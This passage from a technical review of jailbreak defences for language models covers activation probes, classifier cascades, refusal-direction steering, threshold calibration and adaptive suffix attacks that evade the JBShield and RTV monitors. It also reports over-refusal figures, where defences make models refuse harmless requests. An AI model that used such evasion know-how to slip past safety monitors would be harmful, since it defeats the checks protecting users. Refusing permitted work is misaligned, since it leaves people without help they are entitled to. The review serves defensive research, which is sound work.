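$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if the probe scores at most } \tau_1,\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if it scores between } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2,\\ \text{flag} & \text{if it scores at least } \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

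A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, but the margins of error were wide. A cheaper version of the cascade matched Flash's overall performance at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost.

The work informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The paper says that a high score can trigger some mitigation in place of a normal answer, but not whether Gemini refuses, warns the user or reports the account. It is also unclear how closely the deployed probe resembles the ones in the paper. The false positive rates in the table come from test collections, so they are not rates for Gemini's users.

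### Scoring the answer as the model writes it

A prompt monitor has to decide before the model has written anything. A monitor that keeps running during the answer gets more evidence, because a successful attack must eventually produce harmful content. *HARC* observed that the harm and refusal signals recovered during some answers, which also suggests that later tokens are worth monitoring.

Anthropic first used text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks the prompt and another that checks the answer as it is generated, and credits the second with mitigating GCG. This is plausible because a classifier that reads only the answer doesn't receive the suffix. But an attacker can ask the model to answer in code words that look harmless without the prompt.

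Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this by judging the answer together with the prompt, and then made the system cheaper with a linear probe. The probe reads activations from the protected model, Claude. These already contain information about the prompt. At each token $t$, the probe joins the activations from all $L$ layers into one long vector and calculates

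$$z_t = W^{\top}\left[x_t^{(1)};\,x_t^{(2)};\,\dots;\,x_t^{(L)}\right] + b.$$

A positive $z_t$ means that, by the probe's estimate, the exchange is more likely harmful than not. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, the attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe read all layers and higher when it read fewer. These exchanges concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the only subject that the system covers.

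The first of two important changes to the training smooths the score by averaging it over 16 consecutive tokens to get $\bar z_t$. If one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −1, the average is −0.44 and the probe doesn't flag them, whereas 16 tokens that each score 1 would count as harmful. During use, the system replaces this with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number.

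The second change deals with labels. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the opening of a harmful exchange is often innocent. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\left(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

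Here $y$ is the label, $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and $\tau$ was set to 1. If an exchange had two positions, with scores of −4 and 2, the first would get 0.25% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless, even when harmful content follows. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which makes sense because one flag would cut off the rest of the answer.

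With both changes, the probe performed better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 when the researchers set all three to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the text classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers.

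The final system uses this combination in a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier checks the exchange too. The system then calculates

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and refuses if the result is too high. Because the check runs during the answer, a flag can stop the model partway through, after the user has already seen the beginning.

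Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, without acting on its decisions (a shadow deployment). The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. About one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated would have ended in a refusal.

The next table compares the system with the three text-based designs that preceded it. Compute is the amount the safeguards use, relative to the first design.

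| Design | Compute | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe's main contribution was to reduce compute. Its system used about an eighth as much as the text-only cascade but refused slightly more queries. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop from the 0.38% refusal rate reported for the original 2025 system, but the text classifiers had already achieved it without the probe. Some of the refused queries were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate must be somewhat lower than 0.05%.

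A cascade also allows a higher false positive rate in its first stage. RTV's 5% would be far too high for a service that blocked every flagged prompt, but it is close to the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates. A monitor like RTV might be useful in that role, with a more accurate classifier to clear most of its false alarms. One hundred harmless test prompts are too few to show that RTV reaches a false positive rate of 0.05% by itself, since at that rate even 2,000 prompts would produce only one false alarm on average.

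Cunningham and colleagues tested the complete system against human attackers but report no separate test with GCG or other optimised suffixes. The answer comes after the suffix, so the suffix can influence every activation in it, and reading the answer therefore does not give the same protection as taking a maximum over the prompt. But the suffix would have to keep the probe's score low throughout a harmful answer, not just at the last token of the prompt. That should be harder, though only a search for such suffixes would show how much harder.

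## Setting layers, strengths and thresholds, and what they cost

Defenders must choose a direction, layer and strength for steering, and a threshold for monitoring. These settings determine how many attacks the defence stops and how often it disrupts responses to harmless prompts. Researchers choose them in different ways and on different test prompts, which is one reason results for the same method vary so much between papers.

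### Choosing a direction and its layer

The difference in means gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among theirs using the model's output. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as ranking candidates by how much removing each one makes the model comply with harmful requests. To be eligible, a candidate must make the model refuse harmless requests when added, and erasing it must barely change the model's predictions for the first word of its answers to harmless requests.

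To save time, this procedure measures the probability of words that typically open a refusal, such as "I" or "As", instead of evaluating whole answers. Siu and colleagues object that it would count "I can do that!" as a refusal and "Here's why I cannot help" as compliance. The defender also has to know in advance how the model phrases its refusals.

COSMIC chooses a direction from activations alone:

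1. Compute the candidates from 180 harmful and 180 harmless prompts.
2. Find the 10% of layers at which the two groups have the lowest cosine similarity, which is about three layers out of 32.
3. For each candidate, run 100 new harmless prompts with the direction added and 100 new harmful prompts with it erased. Record the average activations at those layers.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

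With $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ as the ordinary averages for harmless and harmful prompts, $\bar a_+$ as the harmless average with the direction added, and $\bar b_-$ as the harmful average with it erased, the score is

$$\cos(\bar a_+, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_-).$$

Adding a good candidate makes harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and erasing it does the reverse. The method also excludes candidates from the last layers and those that disturb the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

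On eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the directions that COSMIC chose generally steered about as well as those chosen from output text, though sometimes worse. COSMIC has an advantage when the output is uninformative. Siu and colleagues tested this by giving six models a system prompt that made them refuse everything. When the prompt was present only while COSMIC was choosing among the candidates, most of the chosen directions worked nearly as well as before. But when it was also present while the researchers computed the candidates, COSMIC could not make up for the poor calibration data, and some directions became useless. In Qwen 2.5 72B, adding the direction made the model refuse only 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 63% when the candidates were computed without the prompt.

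A defender should still check the chosen direction on real answers, because both procedures give weight to how well *erasing* the direction removes refusal, while a defence needs *adding* it to restore refusal. Success at erasing doesn't guarantee success at adding. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were easy to jailbreak by erasing a direction, but adding one produced fewer refusals than in smaller models.

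Reading refusal vectors as words can also narrow down which layers to steer. Cao, Yang and Zhao did this in *SCANS*, a 2025 method for reducing over-refusal. They multiplied the main direction of the vectors from each third of Llama 2 7B by the matrix that turns activations into words. Only the middle third gave words such as "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot". They then applied their method to each third separately and measured perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

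| Layers steered | Perplexity | Harmless XSTest refused | Harmless OKTest refused | Harmful AdvBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 58.0% | 53.7% | 100% |
| First third | 2,946 | – | – | – |
| Middle third | 9.3 | 9.2% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Last third | 8.2 | 12.0% | 7.0% | 98.9% |

Steering the first third of the layers destroyed the model's ability to write, so the researchers did not report refusal rates for it. Steering the middle third gave the best control over refusal but raised perplexity more than steering the last third. This supports the common preference for middle layers, although the test mainly steered the model away from refusal and used no adversarial suffixes.

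### Choosing a strength

Suitable steering strengths can differ between models even more than in *Jailbreak Antidote*. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used a strength of 10 for Gemma and 400 for GPT-OSS in its steering experiments.

Part of the problem is the unit. A strength of 10 means little unless we know how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in that model. One of the steering rules that Siu and colleagues tested uses this gap as its unit. With $r$ as the full difference in means, $\hat r$ as the same vector at length 1, and $\mu$ as the average harmless activation, the rule is

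$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r + (\mu\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r + \alpha r.$$

The method first sets the activation's refusal component to the harmless average, then adds $\alpha$ times the gap between the harmless and harmful averages. At $\alpha = 1$, every prompt's refusal component ends at the harmful average, which is the reset Yu and colleagues used against four attacks. That value is a sensible starting point in any model, but the defender still has to find the best one by testing.

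Defenders usually run a sweep, testing several strengths and measuring the benefits and drawbacks of each. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) evaluates steering by attack success on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak requests, over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and accuracy on MMLU. A defender could set limits on over-refusal and lost accuracy, then choose the strength within those limits that stops the most attacks. For a defence against suffixes, the attack test also needs to include GCG prompts.

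The sweep should include several strengths because stronger steering does not always increase refusal. Siu and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 2 and 3 on five models with weakened safety training or weakened refusal. A strength of 1 lowered attack success by 10 to 20% with little effect on harmless requests. But a modified Gemma 2 9B complied with harmful requests more often at 2 and 3 than without steering, and an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B was about as unsafe at 2 as without steering. Ordinary chat models may behave more predictably, but a defender can't assume that a strength between or above the tested values is safe.

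A refusal count also doesn't show whether steering has damaged the text. GPT-OSS refused 53% of jailbreaks at a strength of 400, but its results on harmless prompts failed a manual inspection. Cao and colleagues found that strengths above 4 sometimes produced nonsense. Between 1.5 and 4, their method was not very sensitive to strength. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed between 9.2% and 10.8%, though refusals on OKTest fell from 7.0% to 0.3%. Their method uses a classifier to decide whether to push each prompt towards refusal or away from it. Once the push is strong enough to work, most of the remaining errors probably come from the classifier, which depends on a threshold.

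### Choosing a threshold

A monitor's threshold is easier to set than a steering strength, because the defender can calculate it from the scores of harmless prompts. To aim for a false positive rate $f$, the defender picks the score $\tau$ that only a share $f$ of them exceed:

$$\frac{\text{number of harmless prompts with score} > \tau}{\text{number of harmless prompts}} = f.$$

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The defender then measures how many attacks score above it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) uses this rate as the strict setting at which an operator would run a monitor.

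A small sample of harmless prompts cannot confirm that a monitor meets a low false-alarm target. If the monitor flags none of $n$ harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000. At the 1% setting that Derya and Sunar report for RTV, two false alarms in 200 prompts are consistent with a true rate between 0.1% and 3.6%.

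Small changes in a threshold can have large effects. SCANS treats a prompt as harmful if its score is at or above the threshold, so lowering the threshold produces more refusals. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Threshold | Harmful XSTest refused | Harmless XSTest refused | Harmless OKTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 71.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 93.5% | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.70 | 99.5% | 33.2% | 8.3% |
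| 0.65 | 99.5% | 46.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 65.2% | 50.0% |

Lowering the setting from 0.75 to 0.70 gained 6 percentage points on harmful prompts but lost 24 on harmless ones. Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 and justify it with results on the same prompt collections they use for their main comparison, so their headline figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Tuning on one set of prompts and reporting results on another would avoid this bias.

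### False alarms when attacks are rare

The effect of a 1% or 5% false positive rate depends on what share of prompts are attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The table shows the results of two settings on this traffic, using RTV's detection rates on suffixes designed to evade JBShield.

| | 5% false alarms, 100% detection | 1% false alarms, 81% detection |
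|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 100 | 81 |
| Attacks missed | 0 | 19 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 49,995 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The last row follows from a general formula. If a share $\pi$ of all prompts are attacks, then

$$\text{share of flags that are attacks} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. When $\pi$ is tiny, the harmless prompts dominate the denominator even if the monitor rarely makes a mistake.

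Neither setting is accurate enough for blocking. The looser one would block 500 harmless prompts for every attack it stopped, and the stricter one about 123. For half of the blocked prompts to be attacks, a monitor that detects 81% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.008%, which is far too low for a test on a few hundred prompts to establish.

Adding a second check changes the choice between the two settings. Suppose a slower classifier examines only the flagged prompts, recognises 90% of the attacks among them, and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. It would confirm 90 attacks and about 500 harmless prompts after the looser setting, and about 73 attacks and 100 harmless prompts after the stricter one. The looser setting catches more attacks because it sends more of them to the classifier, but the classifier must then run on 5% of traffic instead of 1%.

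This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make mistakes independently. If the same unusual prompts confuse both, the second check will clear fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and text classifiers tended to make different mistakes.

JBShield sets its thresholds to maximise the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a percentage point of either rate counts the same. This suits a balanced test set but not ordinary traffic. In the example above, one point of detection is a single attack, while one point of false positives is 9,999 harmless prompts.

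Conditional steering has the same problem, because a switch that fires on 5% of harmless prompts would steer 49,995 of them. Each mistake may do less harm, since a steered model can still give a useful answer. Running the over-refusal and ability tests on the harmless prompts that trigger the switch would show whether it does.

### Attacks and prompts outside the calibration set

These calculations also assume that a defence works as well in use as it did in testing. Chen and colleagues tested that assumption for AlphaSteer, the learned map that leaves most harmless activations unchanged. They fitted it to different sets of attacks on Mistral 7B and measured StrongREJECT scores, shown here out of 100. GPTFuzz alters jailbreak templates written by people, TAP extends PAIR's search to several branches, and the few-shot attack places examples before the request.

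| Attacks used for fitting | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

With only GCG in the fitting set, AlphaSteer scored 8.8 on GCG and averaged 32.3 on the other five attacks. That average is well below the undefended 59.0, so the map learned something the attacks share. But most of the later gains on an attack came when that attack was added to the fitting set. Adding AutoDAN cut the AutoDAN score from 35.8 to 1.9 but the PAIR score by only one point.

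Chen and colleagues were arguing for their own method, which needs no attack examples, but the pattern is too large and regular to dismiss. It is less worrying for a defender concerned only with suffixes. Sheng and colleagues left GCG out of AlphaSteer's training set, and it still stopped nearly all GCG prompts on three other models. A defense fitted to a variety of attacks may therefore protect against ordinary GCG suffixes, even though one fitted to GCG gives limited protection against other attacks.

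Monitors can miss even plain harmful requests if these come from a dataset they weren't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on last-token activations from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using Alpaca for the harmless prompts and one of two datasets for the harmful ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On datasets not used in training, they caught between 0 and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, and wrongly flagged between 5 and 21% of the harmless instructions in Dolly.

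The researchers suspected that the probes had learned the style of the training prompts instead of their harmfulness, and three further results support this:

- A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to activations, usually scored above 95% on the original collections.
- The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly cleared 83 to 100%.
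- On harmless XSTest prompts with alarming words, the false positive rate was 40 to 80%.

Changing the layer, the type of classifier or the model's safety training made little difference. The three models that were asked directly whether prompts were harmful answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so they could recognise harm, but the probes had learned to detect something else.

This is strong evidence against testing a probe only on the collections that supplied its training data, but weaker evidence against probes in general. Alpaca instructions differ from harmful questions in topic, length and phrasing, so a probe can separate the two collections without measuring harm. Some of the rewritten prompts may also be odd enough to look suspicious, since one rewrite suggested in GPT-4o's instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The obvious remedy is to calibrate on harmless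 prompts that share the form and vocabulary of harmful ones. This applies to Wang and colleagues' probes and also to CAST, JBShield, RTV and COSMIC, which all take harmless calibration prompts from Alpaca.

David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tried to improve generalisation by changing where a probe reads. Their monitor appends a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and reads the activation at the end of the instruction. It then discards this extra computation, so the answer to the user does not change. They tested the method on three models and 13 collections, always training the probe without the collection used for testing.

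The instruction to classify raised the probe's AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen 3.5 9B, where it was already close to the maximum. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". On Llama, irrelevant text gave no gain, so the request to classify seems to be what helps. The gain recovers only part of what probes lose on new data. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which leaving a collection out of training lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points.

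A high AUROC is also easier to achieve than a high detection rate at a strict threshold. David and Fomin compare their detection rates at a 1% false positive rate with those of an earlier study, in which a probe caught 43% of its target cases and the best language-model monitor caught about 55%. At 43% detection, the monitor in the base-rate example would miss 57 of the 100 attacks and still flag 9,999 harmless prompts.

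### What steering costs harmless users

Chen and colleagues compared steering methods directly on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests close to the boundary of what models refuse. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was a refusal. The steering field is their own method, and Circuit Breakers uses fine-tuning.

| Model | Undefended | Steering field | AlphaSteer | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
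| Llama 3 8B | 7.4% | 16.6% | 24.4% | 49.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.6% | 23.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |

Both steering methods refused far fewer harmless requests than Circuit Breakers, but still at least twice as many as the undefended models. On Mistral, the steering field refused about 12 times as many. Its lead over AlphaSteer should be treated with some caution because Chen and colleagues trained the field on 500 OR-Bench samples, so the test resembled its training data.

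Standard ability tests would have missed most of this side effect. On Llama 3, accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 78.3% to 77.0% with the field and 76.8% with AlphaSteer. It fell further on Qwen, from 89.9% to about 85.5% with either method, but this loss was still much smaller than the rise in refusals. Both methods are designed to leave typical harmless activations unchanged, and a mathematics problem is a typical harmless prompt. A request near the boundary produces activations much closer to those the methods are meant to move.

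The choice of over-refusal test also matters. In Sheng and colleagues' XSTest results, AlphaSteer reduced the share of prompts Llama 3.1 8B answered by only 1.2 percentage points, but on OR-Bench it raised Llama 3 8B's refusals by 17 points. The models and fitting data also differ, so the test alone may not explain the gap, but a low over-refusal rate on one test does not establish that steering spares harmless users.

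### Steering to reduce over-refusal

Since adding a refusal direction causes needless refusals, subtracting it might prevent them. SCANS does this for prompts that it classifies as harmless. It estimates a refusal vector $v$ from 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts by the difference in means, then steers the middle layers:

$$h' = h + \sigma\,\alpha\,v, \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the prompt seems harmless,}\\ +1 & \text{if it seems harmful.}\end{cases}$$

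To choose $\sigma$, the method appends an agreeable word such as "Sure" to the prompt, measures how the activation changes from the end of the prompt to the end of the added word, and compares this change with the average for known harmful prompts. This comparison is meant to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that the model wrongly refuses, since both may produce much the same activation at the end of the prompt.

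SCANS lowered refusals of harmless prompts by 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest, averaged over two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models. The models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests in AdvBench. Generation was about 2% slower on Llama 2 7B. MMLU scores fell by 6.7 points for Llama 2 7B and 3.1 for Vicuna 7B, but by less than one point for the two 13-billion-parameter models. Cao and colleagues describe general ability as almost unchanged, which is fair for the larger models but not for Llama 2 7B.

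SCANS has no neutral setting, unlike CAST, which leaves a prompt alone when its switch does not fire. If a suffix makes a harmful request seem harmless, SCANS subtracts the refusal direction, which helps the attack. Cao and colleagues tested plain harmful requests, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

Two papers indicate that the concern applies to steering towards compliance more generally. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examines several methods for reducing over-refusal. The steered models generally kept refusing ordinary harmful requests, but jailbreaks worked more often than before steering. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to weaken resistance to jailbreaks most. *Steering Externalities* (2026) builds its vector with CAST's procedure, reverses the sign, and also finds that steering towards compliance makes models more vulnerable to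 jailbreaks.

A likely explanation is that steering towards compliance reduces the model's safety margin. A plain harmful request may start far enough on the refusal side to stay there, while a jailbreak has already moved the request most of the way towards compliance. An operator who uses steering to reduce over-refusal should repeat the suffix tests afterwards, because the model can still refuse plain harmful requests even when it has become easier to attack.

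## How the defences fare when the attacker aims at them

Most of the attack success rates so far come from suffixes found by a search on an undefended model. Such a search selects suffixes that make the model comply, without favouring those that evade a monitor. Testing a defence with these suffixes measures how many get past it by chance, but an attacker who knows the defence can search specifically for suffixes that evade it.

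Suppose a monitor catches 98% of working suffixes in a test with ready-made ones, so 2% get through. An attacker who can run the monitor could collect many working suffixes for one request and use any that passes. If each passes independently with probability 2%, the chance that at least one of $K$ passes is $1-0.98^K$, which is 64% for 50 suffixes and 95% for 150. An adaptive attack usually takes much less work than this because it uses knowledge of the defence to guide the search.

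Steering changes the model's output, so an attacker's search on a steered model adapts to the defence even if the attacker doesn't know its settings. Shen and colleagues tested Jailbreak Antidote this way, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for JBShield's correction. A monitor leaves the output unchanged until it raises an alarm, so an ordinary search gives the attacker no information about how to avoid it.

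### The developers' own attacks on JBShield

Zhang and colleagues also modified AutoDAN, GCG and LLM-Fuzzer (which mutates human-written jailbreak templates) to target JBShield's two concepts. They generated 50 prompts for each model. The table compares the success rates of these modified attacks with those of the ordinary GCG search they ran against the corrected model.

| Model | Ordinary GCG | Adaptive GCG | Adaptive AutoDAN | Adaptive LLM-Fuzzer |
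|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 18% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are strong results, and the researchers conclude that JBShield withstands adaptive attacks. They report an average of 0.4% for AutoDAN, but the five figures average 3.6%, which is still low.

In the two GCG columns, the adaptive attack did much worse than the ordinary one on Mistral and Vicuna 7B, which is a reason for doubt. An attacker who knows more about a defence should do at least as well as one who knows less, because they can always fall back on the ordinary attack. The two columns may not count success in the same way, because the researchers label the adaptive results as a test of the detector but describe the attacks as aimed at the correction. Or the adaptive attacks may have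 been weak. Derya and Sunar could not check this, because they found no detailed description of the attacks and no public code for them.

### An outside attack on JBShield

Derya and Sunar therefore designed their own attack and tested it on Llama 3 8B, where JBShield's developers had reported no successful attacks. Their attacker had white-box access to the model and to JBShield's directions, stored activations and thresholds. The attacker could only add a suffix to the request and had at most 600 search steps per request. An attack counted as successful if the detector raised no alarm and SORRY-Bench, the judge JBShield's developers had used, rated the answer unsafe.

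The first search, run as a comparison, worked against the model's refusal but ignored the detector. It succeeded on 6 of 100 HarmBench requests. The search aimed at the detector succeeded on 47 of the same 100 requests. Its reported success rate is higher, at 53.4%, because it counts only the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix. Both tests used the same model and step limit, so the increase from 6 to 47 is good evidence that a test that ignores the detector can badly underestimate the risk.

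JBShield flags a prompt only when both of its concept scores pass their thresholds, so an attacker can evade it by keeping either score below its threshold. In the strongest test, it flagged none of the 88 prompts.

The 53.4% is the best of five versions of the attack, which averaged 46.2%. Choosing the best version is reasonable when judging a defence, since a real attacker would do the same, but it makes the figure slightly optimistic for the attacker. The developers tested only 50 prompts, but that can't explain the disagreement either. Zero successes in 50 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, far below 47%.

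Recalibrating the detector didn't help. Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt and repeated the attack against every version. The table gives their rates as successes per 100 requests.

| Examples of each kind | Successes against the detector | Successes against the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 29 |
| 20 | 38 | 23 |
| 30 | 47 | 27 |
| 40 | 59 | 35 |
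| 50 | 48 | 29 |

Adding examples did not consistently improve the detector, so its weakness seems to come from the decision rule rather than a poor estimate of the directions. The version with 40 examples did worst, with a reported attack success rate of 64.1%, so the 53.4% in the paper's abstract isn't the highest rate the researchers measured. Because they ran a new search each time, we can't tell from these results whether keeping the calibration secret would protect an operator. Testing that would require making suffixes against one version of the detector and trying them on another.

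An operator might instead flag a prompt when either alarm sounds. This rule would have caught every suffix the attack produced in the five main tests, because one alarm still sounded on each. It would probably also flag more harmless prompts, because the jailbreak threshold isn't calibrated to limit how many of them exceed it. An attacker who knew about this rule would have a reason to silence both alarms, which the search in this test did not do.

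### Why the correction still helped

Against JBShield's correction, the same attack had a reported success rate of 30.7%, or 27 of 100 requests, compared with 47 against the detector. This drop is surprising. If the correction starts only after the detector has identified a jailbreak, as Zhang and colleagues describe, it should not have affected the 47 prompts that evaded the detector, and all of them should still have worked.

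The drop could be explained if each half of the correction has its own trigger, as in Derya and Sunar's own account of JBShield. The detector that still fired would then have turned on its half for every attacked prompt, which fits the earlier finding that either half alone can stop many attacks. Derya and Sunar never make this connection. They call the drop expected because the correction adds a second stage after detection, but that stage can't stop an attack if it never starts. Their discussion of the result again describes a correction for prompts "detected as jailbreaks".

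If this explanation is right, the 27 successes probably underestimate what an attacker could achieve. The researchers stopped each search once the prompt got past the detector and the model no longer refused. They do not describe a search aimed at the correction, so the attacks were adapted much less to the correction than to the detector.

### RTV under attack

RTV flags a prompt when its similarity to the refusal direction is unusual for both harmless prompts and plain harmful ones. Its developers, Derya and Sunar, tested two attacks on it, again using Llama 3 8B and a limit of 600 steps. The attacker knew everything about the monitor, including its 15 readings, the averages and covariances of the calibration prompts, and the threshold. One attack succeeded on 4 of 100 requests and the other on 7.

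Seven successes in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. Even at the top of that range, RTV did much better than JBShield's detector. But an attacker could try both attacks on the same request. If the researchers used the same 100 requests for each attack and no request succeeded with both, the combined rate would be 11%.

These attacks also appear to have been weaker than they could be. RTV missed 6 of 50 ordinary GCG prompts (12%), even though nobody had designed them to evade it. Some of those prompts may not have produced harmful answers, and both samples are small, so the figures do not contradict each other. Still, an attacker with full knowledge of a monitor should have some advantage over one using ready-made suffixes, and these results show none. The researchers also tuned the attack on only 20 requests, and the best setting was at the edge of the range they tried,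 so a stronger version may exist.

The result also depends on RTV's loose 5% threshold. Derya and Sunar did not report an attack designed for RTV at the stricter 1% threshold, where it already missed 19% of the suffixes that targeted JBShield. The 7% figure therefore applies to RTV as the first stage of a cascade, not when it blocks prompts by itself.

### What evading RTV costs

Derya and Sunar report that the stronger attack on RTV took 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. It needed an average of 514.5 search steps per request, compared with 39.6 for JBShield. Because each search was limited to 600 steps, the ratio could not have exceeded about 15.

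The two averages probably don't cover the same requests. The attack on JBShield produced no suffix for 12 of its 100 requests. If those searches used all 600 steps, they alone would add 72 to an average over 100 requests, so an average of 39.6 can't include them. Including them gives

$$\frac{88 \times 39.6 + 12 \times 600}{100} \approx 107$$

steps per request, and RTV then raises the attacker's cost about fivefold.

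RTV's advantage is larger when measured in steps per success. On the same assumption, and counting failed searches, each success against JBShield took about 230 steps, while each success against RTV took 7,350, about 32 times as many. This measure is more useful for an attacker who will accept a harmful answer to any request.

None of these ratios means that the attack needs a lot of computation in absolute terms. Hu and colleagues ran GCG for 2,000 steps on every request in their study of attention, over three times the limit used against RTV. But a longer search might not add many successes. Successful searches took 181 steps on average with the stronger attack and 70.5 with the weaker one. If success became steadily more likely with time, more of these searches should have finished near the limit. This evidence is weak because the attacks succeeded only 7 and 4 times, respectively.

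### Whether looking harmless conflicts with compliance

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV is hard to evade because the attacker has two conflicting goals. The attacker must push activations away from the refusal direction to make the model comply, but they say the prompt needs a positive similarity to that direction at layer 18 to look harmless to RTV. If this were right, it would be important, because better searches could not easily remove the conflict.

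The argument that suppressing refusal conflicts with resembling a harmless prompt depends on changing the sign of the direction partway through. The model answers harmless prompts, so if the direction points towards refusal, they should have low similarity to it, and suppressing refusal should bring an attacked prompt closer to them, as the suffix did in the toy example. If the direction points away from refusal, as the researchers' plots suggest, harmless prompts have high similarity to it, and suppressing refusal raises the attacked prompt's similarity, which again brings it closer to them.

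The attack results also do not clearly support a conflict between evading RTV and making the model comply. If looking harmless made the model more likely to refuse, some prompts should have evaded RTV and then been refused, but the model complied with every prompt that evaded RTV. This is limited evidence, because only about 11 of the 200 attacked prompts evaded it, but it fits better with the two goals being aligned.

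The PAIR prompts that RTV missed are a more direct counterexample, because their fingerprints resembled those of harmless prompts. If any of them jailbroke the model, then a prompt can have a harmless-looking fingerprint and still produce a harmful answer.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. The attack suppressed refusal on 95% of requests but rarely evaded RTV, so evasion was clearly harder. Reducing refusal moves a prompt towards the harmless group, but RTV also requires 15 readings to fit that group's usual pattern. A search could overshoot at one layer, or get one layer right and another wrong. Activations also shift between layers 18 and 32, which makes it harder to control the activations at both layers with one short string. The attacker's goals don't conflict, so a better search might overcome these practical difficulties.

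### The steering field under attack

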